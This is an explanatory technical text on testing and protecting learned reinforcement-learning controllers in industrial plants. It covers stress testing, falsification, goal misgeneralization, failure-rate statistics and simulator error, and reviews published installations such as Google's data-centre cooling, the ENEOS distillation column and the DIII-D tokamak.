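The right response depends on which assumption failed. An unsafe command is the easiest to handle because a fallback controller can replace it before it reaches the valve. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this keeps the system safe if the plant otherwise behaves as modelled. A change in the plant is harder to handle because the monitor can detect it only from its physical effects. Their proof requires the fallback to have taken over when the deviation began, so a real plant needs enough margin to stay safe until the next measurement.

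The fallback must not depend on the assumption that has failed. The three-leaf decision tree is a good backup for a faulty policy, but it reads the same level sensor as the policy, so it is a poor response to a sensor alarm. If the two level sensors disagree, closing the inlet is safer than switching to the tree. If the inlet valve might be stuck, the plant needs a second valve.

The fallback should stay in control until someone has found the cause of the alarm, because a lasting fault may trigger only a brief one. A sudden sensor offset, for instance, produces a single large residual. Mitsch and Platzer write that frequent alarms from a model monitor mean the model needs revising. If the tank's outflow has settled at 0.1, for example, engineers have to repeat the proof with that value before they switch the policy back on.

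Handing control to an operator is a weaker response than an automatic fallback. Operators typically fail one time in ten, according to the Health and Safety Executive's figures. The tank's operator would have less than four minutes to respond and might see a normal reading of 1.4 m on the screen. An operator who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss this one too, and may be out of practice at running the plant by hand after months of watching the policy do it. It is therefore safer for the automatic fallback to act first and for the operator to find out afterward what went wrong.

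## Testing under changed operating conditions

A monitor can detect a change in the plant only after it has begun. Engineers can also make such changes on purpose, usually in a simulator, and test how well the policy performs before anyone relies on it. These tests need no access to the weights, so they work on a policy of any size.

An operating regime is a range of conditions under which a plant behaves in one characteristic way. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses three of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant's regimes, in which the plant makes its two products in mass ratios of 50:50, 90:10 and 10:90. Operators choose these regimes, but a plant can also enter a different regime without anyone choosing it, as when a heat exchanger fouls or winter raises the heating load.

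| What changes | Plant examples | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs that the policy receives | seasonal load, start-up, shutdown, sensor drift | the level starts at 0.3 m, or the sensor reads low |
| How the plant responds | new feedstock, fouled heat exchanger, worn valve | the inlet valve leaks, or the outlet clogs |
| What counts as safe | a product with a lower temperature limit | the rim is at 1.4 m |

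Each row needs a different test. For new inputs, engineers can start the existing simulator from other states or add errors to its readings. For a changed response, they have to change the simulator's equations. For a new limit, they can begin by scoring old runs against it.

Some events, such as start-ups, change many operating conditions at once. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) simulates the start-up of a polymer reactor, which must go from no polymer to 100 kg per cubic metre while staying at 350 kelvin. The reaction runs away at about 365 kelvin, but the exact temperature depends on how much monomer and initiator the reactor holds, so the safe limit changes during the start-up. Policies trained on a plant's records are especially at risk during start-ups because the records contain many hours of steady operation and few start-ups.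 *HOFLON* (2025), which deals with start-ups and changes of product grade, describes training methods that reduce this risk by keeping the policy close to what operators did.

### From hazards to test ranges

Nobody can test every condition, so engineers need a way to decide which ones matter. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), an established method that treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts. Their version works in a loop:

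1. List the losses to prevent, the hazardous states that lead to them and the limits that keep the system out of those states.
2. Split the task into phases and build separate tests for each.
3. For each phase, ask how an action could cause a hazard: by being absent, by being present when it shouldn't be, by coming too early or too late, or by stopping too soon or lasting too long.
4. Vary the conditions to find out when these unsafe actions occur.
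5. Turn the results into operating limits and changes to the training, then return to step 2.

Testers can vary the delay in the inlet pipe to see whether the tank's controller cuts the inflow too late, and vary the sensor error to see whether it adds water when the level is high. They can base the ranges on calibration records, maintenance logs and feedstock specifications. The ranges should extend beyond the conditions expected at the plant, because a sweep in which nothing fails doesn't show how much margin is left.

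Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery drone. They tested one phase of its task, flying around a tree, in increasing wind, with 20 runs per condition.

| Wind (m/s) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s. That limit is too high for anything hazardous, since one failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. Even without wind, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 m, and those runs still counted as successes. A test campaign should score each run against the safety limit from step 1 rather than task completion.

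### Sweeping parameters singly and together

Suppose the tank's inlet valve is worn and leaks, adding water to the inflow the network commands, and the outlet is partly clogged. The table shows the level at which the tank settles.

| Leak (m a minute) | Outflow 0.20 | Outflow 0.15 | Outflow 0.10 | Outflow 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| 0.05 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
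| 0.10 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.00 | overflow |
| 0.15 | 1.88 | 2.00 | overflow | overflow |

An engineer who varies one parameter at a time tests only the seven combinations in the first row and first column, all of which are safe. Testing the full grid takes 16 runs and reveals three overflows.

Sweeping one parameter at a time is still useful because it shows which change made the controller perform worse, which is hard to tell when several things change at once. A full grid, which tests every combination of values, soon takes too long to run as parameters are added. Six parameters with ten values each require a million runs, and a detailed plant simulator may need minutes for each one.

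### Searching for failures

Falsification replaces the grid with a search. A program simulates a run, measures how close it came to breaking the specification, and uses the result to choose the next run. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The margin of a run is

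ρ = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds)

and a negative margin is a violation. The program controls seven points on the throttle's curve and three on the brake's, so it searches for the ten numbers that make ρ as small as possible. Full throttle at the first three points gives a top speed of 119.6, a near miss. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, a violation.

The search uses the margin to choose where to test next. For the tank, the margin is 2.0 m minus the highest level. With only a pass/fail result, 13 of the 16 cells in the table above would read "safe", but the margins shrink from 0.5 m towards zero as the leak grows and the outflow falls, which guides the search to the overflows.

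Most tools use numerical optimisers that start with no information about the system. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead use a large language model and give it the signal names, the outputs over time and the moment when the margin was smallest. Their method needed fewer simulations on average than any other tool on 14 of 21 competition specifications. On six, it typically found a violation at the first attempt, presumably because a name like "throttle" already suggests what to try. A plant's instrument labels might help in the same way.

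Adaptive stress testing chooses disturbances one step at a time, often with a second learning agent that earns reward for causing a failure and loses it for using unlikely disturbances, so it favours plausible failures. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm that recombines parts of earlier runs, guided by a model that predicts which combinations will end in an unsafe state. The algorithm searches for unsafe states rather than low rewards because an unsafe run can still earn a high reward.

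A search can also look for the border between safe and unsafe conditions. The method that Jang and colleagues propose fits a statistical model to the runs so far. The model predicts the policy's score μ(x) under untested conditions x, along with its uncertainty σ(x). The next run uses the conditions with the highest value of

−|μ(x) − c| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

where c is the pass mark, β and γ are constants, and w(x) is large for conditions that are likely in operation. The search thus concentrates on likely conditions where the result is close or unclear. It took 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 280 for adaptive stress testing.

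If a search finds 40 failures in 150 runs, we cannot infer from this how often the policy will fail in service, because the program was looking for conditions that make it fail. To estimate the failure rate, Jang and colleagues draw fresh conditions at random from those expected in operation. A search that finds no failures does not prove the policy is safe, since a different search might have found one.

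### Policies that failed after a shift

In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated submarine reactor that has lost its coolant pumps. The coolant then circulates only because hot water rises, and its flow changes when the submarine tilts. The policy switches eight heaters, which stand in for the reactor's power, and must keep the coolant below about 338 kelvin. During training, the team added errors of up to 1 kelvin to the policy's temperature readings, in whichever direction made its choice of action most uncertain. After an initial transient, the policy kept the temperature within the limit with errors of 4 kelvin, but not with larger ones. It also handled a heat-exchanger fault by turning off more heaters.

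The team found a second weakness by copying the policy into a decision tree. The policy turns on all the heaters when one side of the cooling loop is much hotter than the other. This did no harm in the simulator, where the two sides never differ much in temperature. In a real loop, a blockage might cause a large difference, and ordinary tests would never reach that state.

A modest change in operating conditions can cause a failure when a more drastic one does not. In *Robust Predictable Control (RPC) for Optimizing Fed-Batch Penicillin Production*, Simethy, Bauer and colleagues trained policies for a simulated fermenter under a single set of starting conditions, without disturbances. They then tried 26 other starting concentrations of one ingredient. In one test, the broth exceeded its viscosity limit and the batch stopped early. The batch succeeded when the same policy acted every two hours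 instead of every hour. Simethy and colleagues think that hourly actions came too soon for the policy to see the effect of the previous one. In another test, a policy completed a batch within all limits with every simulated equipment fault switched on at once. An engineer guessing which tests to run would probably have put the faults first and might have left out the timing.

Some policies remain accurate when operating conditions change. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) describes a policy trained to control the plasma in a simulated tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device. Its typical error was 3.2% on the simulator used for training, and 4.3% and 5.3% on two other simulators with different heat transport, density and heating. Most of the larger errors occurred where the heating or the current had already reached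 its maximum, so the policy could not raise it further to correct them.

The same study shows that whether a policy passes can depend on what the test measures. Choi and colleagues subtracted 50 megajoules from the plasma's measured energy. The policy brought the reading back to 268, close enough to the target of 270 to meet the 5% criterion, but the true energy was then about 318. The run showed that the policy responds to its measurements, which is what the team wanted to know. For a plant's owner, however, it is a failure, for the same reason that the tank overflows when its sensor reads low. Tests in a simulator should always score the policy on the true state.

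A change in operating conditions can also make the approval process less reliable. Jang and colleagues' method approves a policy, rejects it or hands control to a conventional controller. On average across a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe. This rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the assumed ones by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Recalibrating with recent data reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. The safety criterion is also lenient, since a policy can fail in up to 5% of runs and still count as safe. For 48-hour Tennessee Eastman runs, that allows about nine failures a year. A failure is a poor combined score for limit violations and slow recovery, not necessarily an accident, so the method is best used to screen out bad policies early.

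### Policies that learned the wrong goal

A policy can also stay competent after a shift but pursue the wrong result. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct, but in training the agent earned the same reward whether it was pursuing the coin or just going right.

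Plants contain many such coincidences. Suppose the tank's level is high only at night during training, when demand is low. The policy might learn to cut the inflow at night instead of when the level is high. If customers then change their working hours, the policy would keep filling a nearly full tank during the day. Engineers can test for this by listing measurements that always moved together in training and varying them separately.

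A little variety in training can help a lot. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze with cheese as the goal, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

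Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions in training may not be enough. If only one training day in 1,000 separates the right rule from the wrong one, a policy that follows the wrong rule loses at most 0.1% of the possible reward, and training may never correct so small a loss. They propose choosing training conditions by regret, the difference between the policy's reward and the highest reward any policy could earn. A policy with the wrong goal has high regret exactly where the two rules disagree, so training keeps selecting those cases. They prove that a policy that nearly minimises worst-case regret can't have this fault to any large degree. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary varied training but still failed in some cases. The proof assumes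 that the simulator can produce the cases where the rules disagree and that the reward is correct in them.

### How much a failure-free record proves

Suppose each test run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0.

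| Runs without failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The drone's 20 clean runs in still air are therefore compatible with a failure in every seventh flight.

If a plant runs continuously for T hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 3/T per hour. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that a learned policy at the Japanese company ran a chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. For those 840 hours, the bound is about one takeover or instance of bad product every 280 hours, or 12 days. The trial was strong evidence that the controller works, but it provided little information about rare accidents.

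To show that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a company would need three million failure-free hours of operation, or about 340 years. One failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours. Demonstrating even a rate of one in 100,000 hours, the best that HSE's guidance lets a company claim for an ordinary control system, would take 34 years. A hundred identical plants could collect three million hours in about three and a half years, but only if they all ran the same weights under similar conditions.

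Independent protection reduces the testing the policy needs. If a float switch fails on at most one demand in 100, and fails independently of the policy, engineers only need to show that the policy drives the level up to the switch no more than once in 10,000 hours. That takes 30,000 failure-free hours, or about three and a half years. They can test the switch itself 300 times in a few days.

Engineers should count a controller's successes separately for each operating regime, because many hours of operation may include few tests of rare conditions. A plant that starts up twice a year collects up to 8,760 hours of operation but only two start-ups, and two successes still leave a failure rate as high as 78% possible. Over the following year, according to Control Global, the ENEOS policy handled daily changes in feedstock and seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C. That year included hundreds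 of feedstock changes but only one summer and one winter.

### Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulator can run three million hours of tank operation in minutes. It can also simulate blocked outlets and broken sensors without harming anyone, and replay the same disturbances for two versions of a policy. Choi and colleagues used the same sequence of random disturbances in all their sensor tests, so any difference between the runs came from the sensor error.

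Even so, slow simulators can't produce enough rare failures by chance. Importance sampling makes the causes of failure more common and then corrects for it. If the runs come from a distribution q instead of the real distribution p, the estimated failure probability is

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed runs x

Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks open in one filling out of 10,000, and a stuck valve causes an overflow a quarter of the time. The true probability of an overflow is then 1 in 40,000, so 10,000 ordinary simulated runs would most likely show none. If the valve is instead made to stick in half of the runs, about 1,250 of 10,000 overflow. Each is weighted by the ratio of the real sticking probability to the simulated one, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weighted total is 0.25 overflows in 10,000 runs, or 1 in 40,000, with a standard error of about 3% of that estimate. Ordinary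 simulation would need about 57 million runs to be as accurate.

The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. If the real valve sticks ten times as often as assumed, the estimate is ten times too low. The method can also miss a cause entirely. If a leak can make the tank overflow but the engineers did not raise its frequency in the test runs, 10,000 runs may never show such an overflow, and the small standard error would make the estimate look more accurate than it is.

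### How simulator error limits the evidence

The failures in a real plant include some that the simulator can't reproduce:

failure rate of the plant ≤ failure rate in the simulator + rate of failures that the simulator hides

More simulated runs reduce uncertainty only about failures that the simulator can reproduce. If the real plant has one failure every 10,000 hours that the simulator can't reproduce, a billion simulated hours can't show that the plant fails less often than that. For example, if the simulator left out the tank's long inlet pipe, the network would pass every run while the real tank overflowed.

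*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* reports that a policy trained on a rough model appeared successful in simulation but was brittle on real laboratory equipment, while one trained on an accurate model worked without further tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a milder case, in which engineers moved a policy from a simulator to a real house. The policy kept the rooms comfortable apart from brief peaks in one of them, less than 1°C above the limit. One of the simulator's main errors was in the heat from sunlight, which is hard to model. An error of that size is harmless in a bathroom, but the polymer reactor has only 15 kelvin between its set point and a runaway.

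Simulators learned from plant records can also mislead because they learn associations, not causes. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own model. If operators always increase the air supply when the water is dirty, such a model may predict that more air makes the water dirtier. Test results for a policy would then reflect the operators' habits as much as the plant's behaviour. The paper's model also leaves out slow changes such as biofilm growth, planned maintenance and the seasons, which are the regime changes the tests are meant to cover.

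Engineers can check a simulator against real data not used to build it. Jang and colleagues compared their simulated paper machine with production records on typical values, variation over time and response to sudden changes. Such records come mostly from normal operation, so they provide the least evidence about the conditions in which failures occur. The team also recommends running the policy in shadow mode, where it receives live measurements but its commands are not sent to the plant. This can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but not how the plant would respond to the policy's actions.

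### Training on many simulators

If no simulator is exactly right, engineers can use domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's parameters at random between training runs so that the policy trains on many different versions. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balances a pole while its mass, inertia and motor response vary by up to 10%. Over 1,000 varied test runs, a policy trained with fixed values earned an average reward of 440, and one trained with varying values earned 643. The test varied the same quantities as the training, so it doesn't show how either policy would handle a change nobody had thought of.

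In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Boitel and Zhang (2026) trained a control policy on a simulated heated room while varying 25 of the room's properties, including its insulation and heat pump. Compared with a policy trained only on the standard room, theirs cost 8.7% more to run in that room but 51.4% less in a room with different properties. In the second room, it still cost 46.6% more than a predictive controller with an exact model of that room. The comparison used only one altered room, and Boitel and Zhang call the training run preliminary.

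In the tank example, training over a wider range of conditions makes the policy less efficient because it can't distinguish a tank whose sensor reads 0.6 m low from a healthy one that is filling up. Training on both can only teach it to keep every tank emptier. Memory doesn't help here because past readings don't reveal the difference. Where they do, a policy can use them, which is why Boitel and Zhang's policy keeps a record of how the room has responded. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes policies trained over wide ranges as robust but inefficient. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) adds that varying too many factors makes the task harder to learn, and cites methods that widen the ranges gradually as the policy improves.

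Varied training also can't replace a good simulator. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an experiment in which varying the simulator wasn't enough to make a policy work on a real four-legged robot. The policy worked only after engineers improved their model of the robot's motors and used random variation for the remaining uncertainty. Engineers at a plant should likewise model the delays and valves they can measure, and vary what they can't. Losing some efficiency to varied training is usually acceptable in a hazardous process, but the policy still has to pass the tests, because varied training is no evidence of how the policy will behave in conditions the training didn't cover.

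### What to repeat after a change

| Change | Tests to repeat | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | all sweeps, searches and failure-rate estimates | hazard list, test ranges, checks of the simulator |
| New equipment or feedstock, or wear beyond the tested range | hazard analysis, checks of the simulator, then all tests of the policy | old failures, as test cases |
| New safety limit | scoring of old runs, then a new search | checks of the simulator, recorded runs |
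| Replaced or moved sensor | tests of sensor error and delay, alone and in combination | tests in which the readings stay within the old error range |

Retraining can change the policy's behaviour anywhere, so engineers can't limit the new tests to the weakness they meant to fix. Senczyszyn and colleagues' loop therefore repeats the tests from every phase after each round of training. Old failures make good test cases, but passing those tests shows only that the known faults are gone. A filter outside the policy remains valid after retraining, but engineers need to remeasure how often it intervenes.

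Retraining also resets the count of failure-free hours to zero, because those hours were recorded with the old weights. A company that retrains its policy every month collects at most about 730 hours on any version, which is too few to rule out an average of one failure every ten days.

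## How plants that run learned controllers are protected

Only a few organisations have published accounts of learned controllers that adjust valves, set points or heating power in real plants. Most of these accounts come from the companies that built or bought the controllers, but they show what the owners rely on for safety.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators said carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the developers let the system send commands directly to the plant. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system.

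Every five minutes, the AI system reads thousands of sensors in the data centre, and its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. It drops actions whose predictions are too uncertain or that would break limits set by the operators, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system checks the instruction against a second set of limits before carrying it out. If the AI system breaks a limit, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over without a sudden jump in the settings.

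At launch, the plant used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before, and about 30% less nine months later. Gamble and Gao write that they gave up some savings by keeping the system within a narrow operating range. They call the operation safe but don't report how often the local checks rejected an instruction or an operator took over, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits were ever needed.

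It is also unclear whether this system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) omits it because no public primary source rules out that it is ordinary predictive control, although a later DeepMind paper describes its own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to this system. Either way, the system chooses actions by searching over predictions, so a proof about the networks alone would not cover the controller.

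### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team working with the equipment maker Trane ran a learned controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, including temperature set points and which machines to run.

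The team had no accurate simulator. They began with less than a year of records from the existing rule-based controller and retrained the networks every day as new data arrived, so a proof about the weights would have been out of date within a day.

Engineers and building managers wrote 59 limits on the actions and 24 on later measurements, such as water temperatures. The controller can check a limit on an action directly. For a limit on a later measurement, it has to rely on its own networks, and it keeps an action only if

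μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction of several networks, σ the spread of their predictions, u the limit and α a constant. If the tank used this rule with α = 2, a predicted level of 1.9 m with a spread of 0.06 m would give 2.02 m, so the controller would drop the action. The rule fails if all the networks make the same mistake, because the spread is then small. Luo and colleagues write that they could not guarantee the limits on later measurements, and that the building managers accepted a small number of violations.

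The building management system separately checks whether each action is safe and can change it before it reaches the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that if no permitted action remains, the controller returns control of the plant to the old rules. This can happen even when the plant has no fault, because contradictory limits can rule out every action, and Luo and colleagues found that the 59 limits sometimes contradicted each other.

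Each trial lasted three months, with the learned controller and the old rules running on alternate days. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept later measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Both controllers broke some limits that the engineers had set too tightly, and the team then revised those limits. Of the published accounts, only this one reports how often a learned controller broke its limits, and the comparison with the old rules makes the figures much easier to interpret.

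The team also came close to inspecting the networks by changing one input at a time, for example moving a chiller's set point by 0.5°F, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. These tests showed that the networks had learned to ignore the actions and predict from the plant's state alone, even though their error on past data was low. This happened because the old rules had rarely varied their settings. Such tests can catch a useless predictor before it controls anything, but they cover only the chosen cases, and the team did not present them as proof of safety.

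### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses a learned policy on a distillation column that purifies butadiene. The policy sets two valves that control how much waste heat from other processes warms the column. Chai (2026), of the automation company Yokogawa, says in *From Automation to Autonomy* that predictive control and rule-based automation had both failed on this task, so operators had adjusted the valves by hand.

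Yokogawa (2022) describes how the companies prepared the policy:

1. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the policy on it. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, written by a Yokogawa vice president, says that this took about 30 learning trials.
2. Engineers checked the policy's choices against past data, including periods when the plant had problems, and then against live data.
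3. Experienced operators judged whether the choices made sense. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, they also typed the policy's valve settings into the control system themselves.
4. The plant connected the policy to its control system and kept its existing interlocks and emergency shutdown. It also planned what staff would do if the AI system malfunctioned.

The third step is a stronger test than shadow mode because the plant responds to the policy's choices, though a person can still refuse them.

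In Yokogawa's customer story, a plant manager recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35-day trial in early 2022 to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls show a weakness in human supervision, since operators can't easily tell whether a move they don't understand is clever or dangerous. The manager was confident because the plant had safety instrumentation and could return to normal control.

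Yokogawa (2023) reports that the policy then ran for most of a year with no problems and no off-specification product, and that it used 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than manual control did. Chai reports three years of full operation by July 2026.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the policy changed during this time. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. The customer story says a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day trial. Chai's slides report no model changes, but also say the model learned new dynamics after a modification in the second year. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but failure-free hours are evidence only about the version in use at the time.

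Even if one version of the controller ran for three years without failing, its true failure rate could still be one a year. That is more than ten times the rate that HSE lets a company claim for an ordinary control system, so the plant still needs its interlocks.

### Yokogawa's later installations

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its learned controllers were running at Fadhili, a major gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that they directly control acid gas removal, using the same algorithm as the ENEOS column. This process uses liquid amine to strip carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from the gas. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, the companies trained the controllers on a simulator,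 then introduced them in three phases.

The first results from Fadhili show 10 to 15% less use of amine and steam, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. The companies say they assessed the controllers' reliability and connected them to the control system so that the plant's existing safety functions apply. They don't say which variables have limits or what happens if the controllers disagree. There is less published safety evidence for Fadhili than for most of the other installations described here, although it probably handles the most dangerous material.

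Yokogawa has since made the technique a standard product. Yokogawa (2026) announced in a Japanese press release that version R7.02 of CENTUM, its main plant control system, would include AI functions from 19 November. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that the learned policy runs in the same field controller as the ordinary loops and that operators watch it on the same screens. If so, a crash of that controller could stop both the policy and the conventional loops meant to take over from it. The remaining automatic protection would then be a separate safety instrumented system.

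A standard product will lead more plants to use learned policies, but each plant needs a policy trained for its own process, so failure-free hours from different plants can't be added together.

### Heating the plasma in a fusion machine

PACMAN is software that lets machine-learning models control DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), mostly from Princeton University and its plasma physics laboratory, describe it in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*. In one of five experiments, a policy trained by reinforcement learning set the power of the particle beams and microwaves that heat the plasma. The policy was meant to make the plasma pressure follow a target and to create a layer that slows the escape of heat.

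The team trained the policy in a simulator. It consists of four networks, one of which looks at the plasma's state and selects one of the other three to set the heating. Three kinds of rule then limit the result:

- PACMAN checks its inputs for signs of error, such as a negative temperature or an old timestamp. If an essential input fails, the policy gives no command.
- If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, PACMAN sends neither and tells the operators.
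- A last step clamps each command between a minimum and a maximum. Lower-level software has its own limits and can refuse a request for too much beam power.

These rules don't use the model's weights, so they suit a laboratory that changes its models often. In gHale (2026), *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, Rothstein says the first model took months to install and the second only days, so a team could retrain a model and try it again a week later.

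The clamps keep each device's command within its permitted range, but a combination of permitted powers might still make the plasma unstable. Rothstein and colleagues write that the clamps guarantee that no bad command reaches the equipment, which is true only if "bad" means outside the range for a single device.

The team is more cautious about the rule that stops commands after an error, because doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action. For example, if the commands stopped while a valve on the tank was fully open, the tank would overflow. The team suggests adding a planned plasma shutdown as a default action, but PACMAN did not have one when they wrote the paper.

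Human operators react too slowly to protect the machine during an experiment, so the software has to do it by itself. Rothstein says a focused operator reacts in seconds, while PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. Operators set the goals beforehand and can study the results between experiments. Some instabilities are too fast even for PACMAN, so the team advises against using it for them.

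The paper shows measurements from one plasma discharge under this policy, which demonstrate that it can run the heating on a real machine. The paper includes no count of clamped commands or safety tests of the policy. DIII-D is a research machine whose discharges last seconds, so the experiment provides little evidence about a power plant that would have to run for months.

### Systems that advise or whose role is unclear

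Some systems marketed as AI for plants only make recommendations. The chemical company Evonik uses one called COMPAS at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Its developers simulated more than a million operating states and trained fast models to reproduce the results. In 1-butene production, the software recommends efficient settings on a dashboard, and an operator decides whether to use them. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications.

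When a controller only recommends settings, an operator can reject a bad one before it reaches the plant. That protection weakens if the operator accepts every recommendation out of habit, and Google's operators wanted to drop the manual step altogether. A company that starts with recommendations should therefore record how often operators reject them, and why, before it uses its experience with them to justify direct control.

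*Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) reports a live trial at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, in which Honeywell's Experion Cognition software made recommendations and automated decisions. The software may control equipment directly, but the article doesn't identify any valve or set point that a learned component changes, so the trial can't be counted as direct control.

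### Which protections recur

| Installation | What the controller sets | Limits outside it | Fallback | Published operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | cooling settings | local control system's own limits | neutral state, then existing rules | nine months |
| Two commercial buildings | 12 cooling settings | checks by the building system | existing rules | three months each |
| ENEOS column | two valves | interlocks, emergency shutdown | normal control system | three years |
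| Fadhili gas plant | acid gas removal | existing safety functions | not described | evaluation under way |
| DIII-D tokamak | beam and microwave power | clamps, lower-level limits | none beyond withholding commands | single discharges |

None of the owners bases its published safety claim on an analysis of the weights. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among its algorithm's advantages, but it attributes the ENEOS plant's safety to tests, interlocks and people. Engineers tried to verify the weights of CERN's cooling tower network, but that network was not in service as of 2023.

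Every installation keeps a conventional control or safety system that can limit the learned controller. Most can also switch back to the plant's previous control method. These protections were easy to adopt because the plants already had them and staff knew how to maintain them. They also stay in place when the developers retrain the policy, which happened daily in the two buildings.

Published accounts rarely say whether the outside limits have their own sensors. If they don't, a sensor fault can defeat them. Luo and colleagues found that the temperature sensors on some chillers had drifted and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. The learned controller adapted to some of these errors, but a fixed temperature limit can't adjust for them.

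### What the public record leaves out

None of these accounts describes an outside limit stopping a learned controller from causing harm, or failing to stop one. The violations in the two buildings come closest, but they concerned operating limits, and the team reports no damage. The protection that levelled the diving F-16 in 2016 has a documented rescue, but the industrial limits have no comparable record. Those limits may have intervened many times without anyone reporting it, or the controllers may never have reached them.

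Owners could show whether a plant's safety comes from the learned policy or from the protection around it by publishing how often each limit changed a command, how often the plant fell back to conventional control, and how often the safety system acted before and after the learned controller was installed. A plant with no accidents and no interventions has a good policy, but its protection is untested. Daily interventions by the limits would show that the protection works and that the policy depends on it.

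Companies also have little reason to publicise a failed trial. Suppose ten companies each run a controller for 35 days, and each controller fails on average once in 35 days. Each trial has a 37% chance of finishing without a failure, so three or four companies would have a perfect record to announce, and the other six or seven might announce nothing. Chai cites a 2023 survey by Boston Consulting Group in which 68% of manufacturers had started using AI but only 16% had met their targets. The survey covers all kinds of AI, but it suggests that disappointing projects are common and seldom publicised. Several articles about the ENEOS column also repeat information from Yokogawa, so they aren't independent confirmation.

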